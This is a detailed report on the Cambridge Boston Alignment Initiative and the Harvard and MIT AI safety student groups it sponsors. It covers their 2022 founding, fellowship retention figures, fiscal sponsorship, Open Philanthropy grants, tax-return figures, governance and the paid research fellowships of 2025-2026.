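# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and AI safety at Harvard and MIT

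## 2022: the student groups at Harvard and MIT and the founding of CBAI

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a US public charity in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that helps students and early-career researchers enter the field of AI safety. It dates from 2022 and grew out of a student reading group. On the donation site Every.org, CBAI says it helps students do research, run fellowships and build careers, and that it supports two student groups, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). On the funding site Manifund, it describes itself as the fiscal sponsor of both groups, which means that it receives and administers money for them because they have no charitable status of their own. Its profile on the job site Built In now describes it as a "nonprofit research organization".

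AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI alignment is the part concerned with making those systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some definitions are wider. Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a profile of an MIT professor who works on alignment, refers to the goals and values of users and of society at large. Most AI safety activity at Harvard and MIT in 2022 was field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field rather than doing the research itself.

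CBAI's founders started with students because, they said, undergraduates and graduate students "can quickly start doing valuable work" on the risks. Yixiong Hao, who co-directs a similar student group at Georgia Tech, thinks he can do little directly in the next three to five years and has "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems". The argument depends on recruits staying in the field and being people who would not have found it by themselves, both of which are hard to observe. It was probably also stronger in 2022 than it is today. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold over three years, so willing newcomers are now much less scarce.

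### From one reading group to two organizations

Alexander "Xander" Davies, then a Harvard undergraduate, started the Harvard group in the spring of 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST). He told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that he had come across arguments about dangerous AI while doing machine learning research, and that he wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested. The early group was small and fairly selective. It looked for students considering a career in alignment, gave them dinner once a week, and spent about half of each meeting reading silently.

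By the end of that summer, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT were reading alignment papers together, and three months later there were two organizations. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the organizers posted in December 2022 to help similar groups elsewhere, describes how this happened. It is the main source for that autumn and is unusually frank, but it is the organizers' account of their own work.

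Less is on record about how MAIA began. Zero G Talent's profile *Kaivalya Hariharan*, which draws on data from the startup investor Y Combinator, lists Hariharan, then an MIT student, as MAIA's founder. The *Update* credits individuals with specific programs but doesn't name a founder for MAIA.

The organizers had meant to spend the autumn on machine learning skills and on research. They received more good applications than they expected for their introductory fellowship, a part-time weekly reading group for newcomers, and it took over most of the semester. They still managed a good deal besides:

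- an office near Harvard, where members worked, met and held weekly socials
- two AI governance reading groups
- a group at MIT on the science of deep learning, with about eight active members
- a mentoring scheme that paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with safety and governance researchers
- an AI forecasting group, and question-and-answer sessions with outside researchers, among them Chris Olah and Richard Ngo

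The Harvard group kept growing. In March 2023, The Crimson reported that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and that roughly 50 other students were in its fellowship.

### The introductory fellowship in numbers

Over 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 of those enrolled (46 percent) were still attending when the *Update* appeared, including undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science.

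The 60 people who stayed were four times as many as in the original group, evidence that many technically trained people would spend two hours a week reading about alignment for most of a semester. The reasons the other 70 left are unknown from this count. It was also taken before the program ended, and there is no comparable course against which to judge the 46 percent retention rate. The governance groups kept 14 of their 15 participants, but a commenter who was organizing at Stanford suggested that those 15 were mostly people already committed to the subject. The commenter also wondered whether groups of ten were too large and had driven people away.

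*AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, which describes the curriculum and was published in January 2023, reports attrition of around 40 percent, while the December figures imply 54 percent. The 40 percent may cover Harvard alone, since the ratings published with it are for the Harvard groups and MIT lost many more people. A different definition of dropping out would explain the gap equally well.

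Participants rated the Harvard program 8.6 out of 10. When asked how far they were considering a career in AI safety, they averaged 4.7 before the program and 7.4 after it. This is the closest thing to a measured effect from that semester, but the organizers warned that it is weak evidence because the respondents were not the same people both times. About 45 percent responded to the first survey and 65 percent to the second, and the least interested participants had presumably left in between. Hypothetically, if 60 percent of participants had stayed and 40 percent had left, with starting averages of 6.0 and 2.75, the overall starting average would still be 4.7. But those who stayed would have risen by only 1.4 points, about half of the apparent 2.7.

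Evaluators of other programs have had the same difficulty. Arb Research's preferred estimate was that 7.9 percent of participants in AI Safety Camp, a training program, had become safety researchers because of the camp. The estimate fell to 1.6 percent if nobody who ignored the survey had become a safety researcher because of it.

### How the organizers recruited and taught

The organizers advertised on the mailing lists, course sites and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, then asked well-connected members to write directly to friends and problem-set partners. Davies worded most of the messages and adapted them to each audience. The messages presented alignment as a set of interesting technical problems that also happen to be extremely important, and put much less weight on the moral case. The organizers believed this emphasis worked and recommended it to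 others, though they never tried the opposite pitch. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has since become blunter, and its *About MAIA* describes "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI".

The organizers wanted facilitators with research experience, which they thought improved the discussions and made the reading groups look serious to newcomers. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organizers had recruited most of them over the summer, before term began.

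The syllabus came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). His version had seven 90-minute meetings, with the reading done at home. Sam Marks, who organized the fellowship, and his colleagues expanded it to ten two-hour meetings and had participants do all the reading during the meetings.

At each meeting, participants silently read a text on paper, discussed it, and then moved on to the next, with food on the table. Slower readers needed about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so facilitators kept extra readings at hand for whoever finished early. They also had to cut good conversations short to leave time for the next text. Marks wrote the facilitators a guide with suggested timings and advice on which readings to drop if a meeting ran late.

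He and Davies had used the take-home format at Harvard the previous spring, and both preferred the new one. Participants seemed to understand the readings better, perhaps because nobody was rushing through a paper on the way to the meeting, and the discussions were livelier. These were impressions from comparing the two formats, and the organizers acknowledged that facilitators, smooth logistics and selective admissions mattered too. The published curriculum settled at eight two-hour meetings, and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the outline of an eight-week course, still assigns no work outside the weekly meetings.

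The organizers also revised the readings as they went. The 13 groups met on different days, so the groups that met early in the week tried each text first. If a text didn't work well, the organizers looked for a clearer account of the same idea, or sometimes changed the topic, before the later groups met. They occasionally gave groups different texts and compared the results. This may be the easiest part of the method for another university to copy.

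Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan organized two retreats, which drew 85 different people in total. Keen newcomers spent time with facilitators, mentors and guests from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the safety research group Redwood Research, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organizers called the retreats "unusually impactful". Their evidence is what people said during or soon after an intense weekend with possible future employers, which should count for less than what they did a year later. The reader from Stanford thought the events sounded more like small conferences than retreats, and asked whether smaller ones would have let people get to know each other better.

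More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them nearly full-time. That makes at least 120 hours a week, or two hours for every newcomer who was still attending the fellowship in December, although those hours also went into the office, the retreats and the groups' other activities. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a model from July 2023, uses the Harvard and MIT groups as examples of "high-cost, high-engagement" student groups. The organizers advised smaller groups to get one or two core programs right before adding more.

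### What went wrong

MIT was the main disappointment. Its programs lost significantly more participants than Harvard's. The organizers were still working out why, but they suspected the later start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends joining together, and perhaps an MIT-specific aversion to reading groups.

The organizers thought the office mattered a lot. Almost all of the Harvard group's meetings took place there, which simplified logistics and gave newcomers a reason to stay and talk to members, while MAIA moved between classrooms. A fixed room quite plausibly helped, but the MIT groups differed from the Harvard ones in at least three other ways, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison how much the room contributed. The organizers planned to open a MAIA office in February 2023 and work on the other suspected causes at the same time, which was sensible but would make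 it no easier to isolate the office's effect.

They also thought they had neglected their existing members. MAIA put so much effort into beginners that it held no advanced meetings until late in the term, and students who already knew the basics had little to do. The mentoring scheme might have filled the gap, but it only began in late October, and most of its students did little research that semester. One organizer guessed in the comments that six to ten projects were under way, each with one to three students who had almost no research experience. He thought the projects were valuable mostly as training, and when he pitched some of them he told students that the results would probably not be useful for alignment.

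Another mistake was the order of the syllabus. Many participants said their favorite part was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. The *Update* gives this as a reason to teach technical material sooner. That may well be right, but the preference came from people who had stayed, so it is not known whether an early week on interpretability would have kept the rest.

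The remaining complaint was that the organizers' own administration involved unclear responsibilities, duplicated work and stress. For the spring, they promised to divide tasks better and to offer more for experienced members (groups that reimplement published papers, a second-level alignment course and more research openings), opportunities over the winter and summer breaks, and teaching materials that other universities could use.

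### The worry about capabilities

Teaching students about AI may also help to produce what AI safety researchers fear, because safety research needs much the same machine learning skills as "capabilities" work, the field's term for work that makes AI systems more powerful. The Harvard group had conceded from the start that some of its members might go on to build harmful systems.

An organizer from the University of Southern California raised the subject again in the comments on the December report. He asked whether it would be better to use ML Safety Scholars, a curriculum built on coding projects and published machine learning papers, which his own students had seemed to prefer. The organizer who replied thought it looked good and that it was perhaps a mistake not to have considered it. But he warned that anyone who advertises a course on AI will attract people who are excited about AI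 and "don't care much about the safety angle", and many of those who had joined the Harvard and MIT research program seemed to be like that. To some extent he welcomed them, since the course was a chance to persuade people who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, but he did not want to spend the groups' resources on teaching machine learning to students who would then leave to do it.

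His remedy was to teach the safety material first. Ngo's course opens with several weeks on why advanced AI might be dangerous, and people who find this dull can leave before the technical part. He also mostly did not worry that the technical part could advance AI capabilities.

This filter is reasonable, but it conflicted with two other things the groups were doing. Their outreach led with technical interest, which attracts students who like AI and are indifferent to the risk. The groups also planned to introduce technical material earlier so that fewer people would drop out, but this would shorten the period in which indifferent students were supposed to leave. Some of the attrition that the organizers counted as a failure may have been the filter working. The conflict is reduced because interpretability is itself safety research, and students who come for the technical puzzles may come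 to care about the reasons for it, though nobody at the time measured how many did.

AISST's later practice at Harvard avoids part of the problem, because its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* expects participants to know the basic concepts of machine learning already. Career outcomes are harder to interpret. MIT AI Alignment lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the employers of its members and alumni, but both companies employ safety researchers and also build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, so readers can't tell from the employer alone which kind of work a former member does.

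### The founding of CBAI

On December 2, 2022, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and Alexandra Bates announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do good. The initiative aimed to bring more talented people into research on reducing the risks of AI by supporting infrastructure, research and outreach around Boston, in both governance and alignment. The founders set no target number of researchers and no deadline.

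At least three of the four founders had just spent the autumn working on the student groups. The needs the founders listed for the area (offices, advanced programs, research, events, internships and jobs) closely match the shortcomings the student organizers had found in their own semester. A group that depends on a dozen students giving ten or more hours a week can collapse within a year as they graduate. A charity with full-time staff could hold leases and keep programs running as the students changed. The founders did not state this reasoning, but the jobs they advertised fit it.

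CBAI's first activities were supporting the two groups and organizing a winter machine learning bootcamp, planned for January 2023 with a curriculum from Redwood Research. The bootcamp was for students who were interested in AI safety but had little experience of machine learning. It would teach the skills that raised the worry about capabilities, so it relied on admitting the right students. The founders were also hiring full-time generalists in Boston to work as co-director, technical director or program lead, operations director or operations associate, depending on the person. They promised to reply before the end of the year to everyone who applied by December 14.

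## From 2023: student groups, offices, training courses and funders

Before CBAI existed, another charity received the grant for the Harvard students' first office. Longterm Wiki's *Harvard AI Safety Office* reports that in August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $250,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, to rent and refurbish a temporary space for one year. From 2023, CBAI took on this role for both groups.

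### How fiscal sponsorship works

Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains the most common legal forms of fiscal sponsorship. Under "Model C", the sponsor accepts donations and passes them on as grants to a group that stays separate and handles its own legal affairs. Under "Model A", the group becomes a program of the sponsor and is not a separate legal entity.

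CBAI appears to use Model A. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, an entry in a database of grants, describes CBAI as the Model A sponsor of AISST and MAIA. It adds that CBAI doesn't specialize in sponsorship but will consider other programs that fit its mission. MIT AI Alignment calls CBAI its "parent organization", which is also consistent with Model A. Only the written agreements between CBAI and the groups could show for certain which model it uses.

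The largest grant for the Harvard group alone was $550,000. Good Ventures' *Harvard AI Safety Team* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended it in November 2023 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it has long paid for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The money probably went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that holds and distributes money for donors. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, lists exactly $550,000 from that charity to CBAI in 2023.

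The money belonged to CBAI once it arrived. *The Models*, a summary taken from a standard handbook on fiscal sponsorship, explains that a Model A sponsor receives grants as its own assets and pays the project's bills directly. So CBAI would have paid for AISST's rent, dinners and staff as the costs came up, rather than sending it a check for $550,000. The money can't be traced further because the available figures for CBAI's spending cover the whole charity and do not separate Harvard from MIT.

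*A White Paper on Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship* (2011), by TSNE, a Boston charity that has sponsored projects since 1959, explains that under Model A the sponsor is also the legal employer of a project's staff. The sponsor withholds their payroll taxes, insures them and is liable for what they do at work. Unpaid student organizers count as CBAI's volunteers. A project with no legal existence can't sign a lease, so CBAI is presumably the tenant of both student offices.

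CBAI must also keep control of the funds and keep records showing that they went to charitable purposes. If it doesn't, it could lose its tax exemption. Holdings' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* dates the tax authority's ruling on that exemption to November 2023, the same month as the Harvard grant.

The students run their groups from day to day, but CBAI's board has final authority. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscally sponsored entities … Model A* compares a project's leaders to other department heads, whom the charity's board can overrule or dismiss. The sponsor's insurance and limited liability usually protect these leaders. The agreement normally lets the project's founders move it to another sponsor if the current one approves the choice. MAIA is also a recognized MIT student group with a faculty advisor, the physicist Max Tegmark, so it presumably must follow the university's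 rules too.

Sponsors usually charge for these services. Northeastern University School of Law puts the normal Model A fee at 10 to 15 percent, which would be $55,000 to $82,500 on $550,000. It is unclear whether CBAI charges the student groups.

### Offices and staff time

The 2022 organizers had blamed MAIA's poor retention partly on its lack of an office, and office space was among the first things Open Philanthropy paid for through CBAI. One grant of $143,751 went toward renting space for MAIA, and another of $151,678 went toward a lease for the Harvard group. In December 2023, a further $612,470 covered MAIA's running costs and office.

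AISST now holds its reading groups in an office in Harvard Square. In January 2025, CBAI's address was the second floor of 66 Church Street, also in Harvard Square, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2025). According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* (2026), members get computing power, research tools and access to MAIA's office at any hour. The introductory groups also meet there, with dinner provided.

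The support includes staff time, which is harder to measure. On Manifund, CBAI lists "administrative support" for the student teams among its services, and under Model A this would mean payroll, bookkeeping, insurance and tax returns. The treasurer's hours and pay in 2024 give some idea of the effort. Annie Barnett worked 40 hours a week as treasurer until June and earned $38,440. Her successor, Carson Ezell, worked five hours a week and earned $8,143. Barnett probably did much more than keep the accounts, so the drop in hours doesn't necessarily mean that the groups got less help.

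### The student groups in 2026

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has grown since its difficult first semester and now counts more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace. It does not define "active", and the two numbers probably measure quite different levels of commitment. The office may have helped MAIA grow, and the enormous rise in public interest in AI since 2022 surely did.

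Applicants for MAIA membership need to have completed its introductory fellowship or have equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research. The application takes about an hour, and the student board decides case by case. Independent researchers and students from other universities can join if they live around Boston. Members meet weekly to discuss current research and can talk with visitors in small groups. Recent visitors include Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, Josh Clymer of OpenAI and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for over two decades.

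The introductory fellowship is still the usual way to get involved. The autumn 2026 round began in the week of September 28, in sections of about ten people with two facilitators each. A commenter questioned that group size in 2022, but a second facilitator may make it easier to manage. A summer version runs online with about six people and one facilitator per section. The eight-week program covers the pace of AI development, experimental evidence of misalignment, how it could cause harm, technical remedies, policy and careers.

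MAIA sends its students to Harvard to study policy. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that has drawn students from Harvard's law, business and government schools and from its college and PhD programs. Participants compare strategies that are hard to reconcile, such as pausing AI development, securing American dominance and cooperating internationally. They also discuss legal liability, export controls on computer chips and whether governments should require disclosures from AI companies.

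AISST's current size is harder to establish. It reports over a hundred applicants each for its policy and technical fellowships and says it accepts about half. These figures may date from 2023, because the technical fellowship's page invites applications for spring 2026 but lists only four past rounds, the last in autumn 2023. The last membership count is from March 2023, when The Crimson reported 35 members.

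Every semester the two groups hold a joint weekend retreat with students, professors and people who work in AI safety. Participants have built transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) from scratch and reproduced published papers. The retreats continue those held in 2022, apparently with more technical work and less emphasis on career decisions.

Three years after AISST began, its members planned a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. In May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended $140,000 to CBAI for the conference. The aim was for researchers, policymakers and public intellectuals to discuss how to live in a world transformed by such AI. The grant record describes the plan but doesn't show who came or what they concluded.

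### The training courses

Reading groups teach people why alignment might be hard, but alignment research usually requires programming, so CBAI had planned a January 2023 bootcamp using Redwood Research's curriculum. That month, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $284,629 for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and for a student research program at Harvard and MIT.

CBAI's current course is CAMBRIA, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment. It condenses the curriculum of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, into three weeks. *ARENA 8.0* (2026) advertised a course of four to five weeks, the first of which was an optional review of neural networks.

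Participants need to know the programming language Python and some linear algebra. They work through coding exercises on transformers, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and interpretability. By the end, they should be able to reproduce a machine learning paper in PyTorch, a standard software library. Someone who can rebuild a published experiment can also modify it, and much early research consists of making such modifications.

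*CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a participant's account of the first course. The writer came from Argentina and had been a student or staff member on several other AI safety programs. The 20 participants, who programmed in pairs, were mostly from leading US universities, with others from as far away as Australia and Vietnam. The writer liked that their backgrounds differed a great deal, because partners could teach each other tricks and ask basic questions without embarrassment.

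They hardly used AI models for the exercises, though they could use them freely for the final project. The writer felt more ownership of the work when coding by hand. The teaching assistants were much better than others the writer had met at top universities.

The writer's criticisms were mostly about time. The course was so full that it was easy to get lost in the details of the code and forget what they were for, and the final project was too short. The writer suggested recap sessions and one organized social event a week, but recommended the course "wholeheartedly". This is one person's opinion from right after the course ended, but the complaints are believable because the course squeezed a longer curriculum into three weeks.

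CAMBRIA has spread beyond Massachusetts. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *CAMBRIA Summer 2026* listed a cohort in New York from July 6 to 24, 2026. MAIA offers its members the ARENA material with paid teaching assistants, so a student at MIT can learn much the same things without spending three weeks of vacation on a course.

Much less is known about a cybersecurity bootcamp that Open Philanthropy funded in 2024. The grant records don't include its syllabus, and they give conflicting figures for its cost. CBAI also received three successive grants, of $38,220, $66,950 and $78,000, for multi-day workshops for people who run university AI safety groups. These workshops may be how methods from Harvard and MIT reach other campuses, as the organizers had hoped in 2022.

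### The grants

The table lists the grants to CBAI from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Several of the funder's descriptions don't give the grant's date but do indicate when the previous grant was made, so the date can be estimated.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge; student research program | Longterm Wiki |
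| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the student groups | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| Probably 2023 | $143,751 | Office rent for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for university group organizers | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
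| December 2023 | $612,470 | Running costs and office for MAIA | Good Ventures |
| Probably December 2023 | $66,950 | Second organizers' workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | $78,000 | Third organizers' workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | Coefficient Giving |
| May 2025 | $350,000 | Summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |
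| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |

The listed grants total $4,016,246. About $2.6 million, nearly two-thirds, was specifically for the two student groups' offices, outreach and running costs, so CBAI mainly funded those groups in its first two and a half years. The May 2025 fellowship grant was the first on the list for paid, full-time research fellows.

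The list ends in May 2025 but is probably incomplete. MIT AI Alignment still names its funder as Coefficient Giving, a name the grantmaker adopted later in 2025. Tax filings also appear long after the payments they record.

### CBAI's accounts

Grantable gives these figures from CBAI's tax returns:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,497,763 | $1,968,408 |
| Expenses | $1,128,480 | $1,106,851 |
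| Total assets at year end | $374,343 | $1,361,474 |

These copies come from a database and should be read with some care. For example, Grantable labels the 2024 return as the form for private foundations but elsewhere describes CBAI as a public charity.

The funders' own filings help check CBAI's revenue. They show payments from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related grantmaking body. Grantable lists Good Ventures' only payment, $151,678 for the Harvard office, under 2024. If it belongs in 2023, the payments for that year total $1,497,664, which is $99 less than CBAI's entire revenue.

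The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payments, $2,399,420 over the two years, are almost certainly money already counted in the table, not a second major source. Its 2023 payment equals the Harvard grant, and its 2024 payment of $1,849,420 is exactly the sum of three other grants: $1,170,000 for both groups, $612,470 for MAIA and $66,950 for the second workshop.

The rest of CBAI's 2024 funding is harder to reconcile. The Action Fund reported paying $180,000 for the cybersecurity bootcamp, over four times the $42,807 in the grant record. With that payment included, CBAI would have received $61,012 more than its stated revenue. Adding the $42,807 and the $78,000 for the third workshop to the Silicon Valley money instead gives a total within $1,819 of revenue. This suggests that the $180,000 went elsewhere, came in another year or was partly returned, but the near match could also be chance.

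CBAI spent much less than it received, and by the end of 2024 its assets would have covered almost 15 months at that year's rate of spending. But much of the $1.17 million for the student groups, awarded only that October, was presumably still unspent, so the reserve was less comfortable than it looks. CBAI also gives away a little money. Grantable's *CAMBRIA* shows that in 2023 it gave about $56,000 to two organizations in Berkeley, with $45,000 going to Atlas Fellows and $11,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills.

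### The board and the reliance on one funder

In the 2024 filing, Kuhan Jeyapragasan was president, Trevor Levin secretary, and Sam Marks a board member. Each worked about an hour a week without pay. Ezell was treasurer from June. Jeyapragasan, Levin and Ezell were still the officers when CBAI filed its statement in California in January 2025.

Jeyapragasan, Levin and Marks had all run parts of the 2022 programs, so they knew the student groups well, which is useful in a board with final authority over them. But they were also supervising programs they had largely designed, and an outsider might have asked harder questions about whether the programs worked.

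Nearly all of CBAI's known income in 2023 and at least 94 percent in 2024 seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. Others can donate through CBAI's pages on Every.org and Manifund, but its Manifund balance was zero, and there is no sign of another large donor in these years.

Relying on one funder lets a small charity's staff spend their time on students instead of fundraising. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Harvard group before CBAI existed, so it already knew the work it was funding. But if Open Philanthropy changed its priorities, CBAI could lose the offices, the bootcamps and both groups' budgets at once. Model A increases this risk because AISST and MAIA have no legally separate funds to fall back on. If CBAI got into financial trouble, anything it holds for them could also be at risk.

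A single funder could also influence what students learn, even unintentionally, because organizers who depend on it have a reason to share its view of which risks matter most. Most of the grants are for broad purposes such as running costs, rent and outreach, which leaves recipients a good deal of freedom. AISST's policy readings include conflicting positions, which is mildly reassuring, though students can read about a range of strategies for reducing a risk without debating whether it deserves so much attention.

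Levin reportedly worked at Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants to CBAI, while serving on CBAI's board. This would be a conflict of interest even if he did nothing improper, and his unpaid role at CBAI reduces it without removing it. The usual remedy is for the employee to take no part in decisions about the grants. Open Philanthropy may well have required this, but it is not known whether Levin stepped aside. Either organization could clarify this with a short public statement.

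## 2025 and 2026: paid research fellowships and a larger staff

In the summer of 2025, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) began paying people to do AI safety research full-time. Until then it had mostly supported students who attended a weekly reading group alongside their courses. In its first announcement, CBAI offered up to 15 fellows $8,000 each for two months of work, with a mentor, a research manager, and free lunches and dinners.

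CBAI has said more about what fellows gain than about why it made the change. In its call for spring 2026, it promised them research experience, close mentoring, contacts in the field, and credentials in the form of papers, blog posts or demonstrations. In *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, the founders had emphasized the number of researchers. The fellowship's funder also hoped for "meaningful research outputs", according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship*.

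There is a practical reason for the paid fellowship that CBAI hasn't stated. Research takes long stretches of time, which students rarely have during term, and most students in the 2022 mentoring scheme did little research. Someone who works 40 hours a week for nine weeks puts in 360 hours. A student who can spare five hours a week would need 72 weeks to match that, which is more than two academic years. The fellowship pays for those hours, and it costs much more per person than a reading group with dinner.

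### Three cohorts

The table compares the terms that CBAI advertised. The summer 2026 terms come from Ogar's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (2026), except for the number of places, which comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months, from June | February 2 to April 10 | June 8 to August 10 |
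| Planned places | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | 30 |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Housing | Provided, or up to $2,500 a month | Provided | Provided for fellows from outside Cambridge |
| Computing power | Included, amount not given | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Mentors' institutions (selection) | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Harvard, MIT, Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, Institute for Progress | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Institute for Progress, RAND |

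The spring stipend was the same amount as the first but covered ten weeks, so it came to $800 a week, compared with roughly $920 the summer before. The summer 2026 stipend is higher, at about $1,110 a week, but that is still equivalent to only about $58,000 a year, plus housing and meals.

In 2025, CBAI's calls listed mentors from three companies that build AI systems, but by summer 2026 the mentors' named institutions were universities and policy organizations. The change may mean little, because the 2026 lists end with "and others". In *CBAI is hiring Research Managers*, a notice probably from late 2025, CBAI's director of operations, Maite, still gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of where mentors worked.

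CBAI's announcements give the number of places but not how many people applied or took part, so it is impossible to say how selective the program is or whether it filled. CBAI also planned an autumn cohort for 2026, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

### From application to extension

PhD students who applied for summer 2026 filled in a general form by April 12. Those whose forms were good enough had a 15-minute interview with CBAI. Depending on the mentor, they might then get a written question or a test task, and applicants for technical projects also had their coding skills checked. The last step was an interview with the mentor.

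For the spring cohort, CBAI had listed the mentor's task before its own interview. The summer order seems kinder to applicants, since CBAI can turn some people down after 15 minutes instead of after an unpaid test. Mentors had a large say in both rounds. Spring applicants could read on CBAI's website what each mentor was looking for and which projects were available, so they were applying to work with a particular person as much as to join a program.

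Each mentor spends one or two hours a week with a fellow, or 9 to 18 hours over the nine-week fellowship, which isn't much for someone new to research. CBAI therefore employs research managers, who meet fellows often and help them when they get stuck. Managers spend 70 percent of their time on this work and 30 percent on reading groups, workshops and speakers, according to CBAI's job advertisement *Research Manager, AI Safety*. A manager might help a fellow find the relevant literature, work out why an experiment is failing, collect data or choose a statistical method. The fellow and the mentor decide what to study. A manager who contributes substantially can become a co-author if the fellow and mentor agree.

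Maite advertised for two managers, one full-time and one working about 20 hours a week. If they had spent 70 percent of their hours on a full cohort of 15, each fellow would have had almost three hours of a manager's time a week. That is more than the mentor gives, so the quality of the managers probably matters a lot to how a project turns out.

CBAI judges research managers by what their fellows achieve, such as publishing papers or getting jobs at leading labs. This gives managers a reason to help their fellows. But managers also review and interview applicants, and the easiest way to have successful fellows is to admit people who would have succeeded anyway. CBAI would need to compare its fellows with similar applicants it turned down to know how much the program contributed.

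Fellows can enter the Harvard Square office at any hour and, according to the spring call, share a workspace with members of the two student groups. CBAI expected spring fellows with mentors in the Cambridge area to spend at least one day a week in the mentor's lab. The computing allowance of up to $10,000 covers rented processors and paid access to AI companies' models. The allowance matters most for experiments on large models, which few students could pay for themselves.

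Each fellow should finish with a piece of work such as a paper, a blog post, a policy report or a demonstration. Nine or ten weeks is often too short to finish a paper, and CBAI offers funded extensions to fellows who want to continue. About half of the first cohort received extensions of one to four months. For summer 2026, CBAI raised the maximum to six months, almost three times the length of the fellowship itself.

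### Who can take part

The fellowship is open to undergraduates, master's and PhD students, postdocs and recent graduates, provided they are at least 18. Fellows must work in person in Cambridge and already have permission to work in the United States. CBAI doesn't sponsor visas, according to both *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)* and *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. CBAI does accept OPT and CPT, two schemes that let international students at US universities take work related to their degree.

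A Vietnamese student at MIT may therefore be eligible, but an equally good student in Hanoi is not, because the rule excludes most people living outside the United States. CBAI understandably wants to avoid the cost and delay of visas for a nine-week program. A remote version would reach more of these people, but they would lose the contact with mentors and other fellows that CBAI presents as a main attraction.

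The dates also made the spring cohort hard for undergraduates to join. It ran from February to April, during the semester at most US universities, so they would normally have had to take leave to work full-time elsewhere. Spring places probably suited recent graduates and PhD students with flexible supervisors better. Free housing does make it easier for Americans from outside Boston to come, while the student groups' evening meetings were practical only for people already in the area.

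### What a place costs

The $350,000 grant for summer 2025 works out to about $23,300 for each of the 15 places. A fellow's stipend was $8,000, and two months of the maximum housing allowance would add $5,000. That leaves about $10,300 per place for meals, computing power, research managers, events and any other expenses.

This is only a rough guide, because the grant may not have been the whole budget and the cohort may have been smaller than planned. With ten fellows, for example, the grant would come to $35,000 each. CBAI also hasn't said what it paid for the extensions or which funds it used. If seven fellows had each stayed for two and a half months at the original $4,000 a month, their stipends would have cost $70,000, a fifth of the grant.

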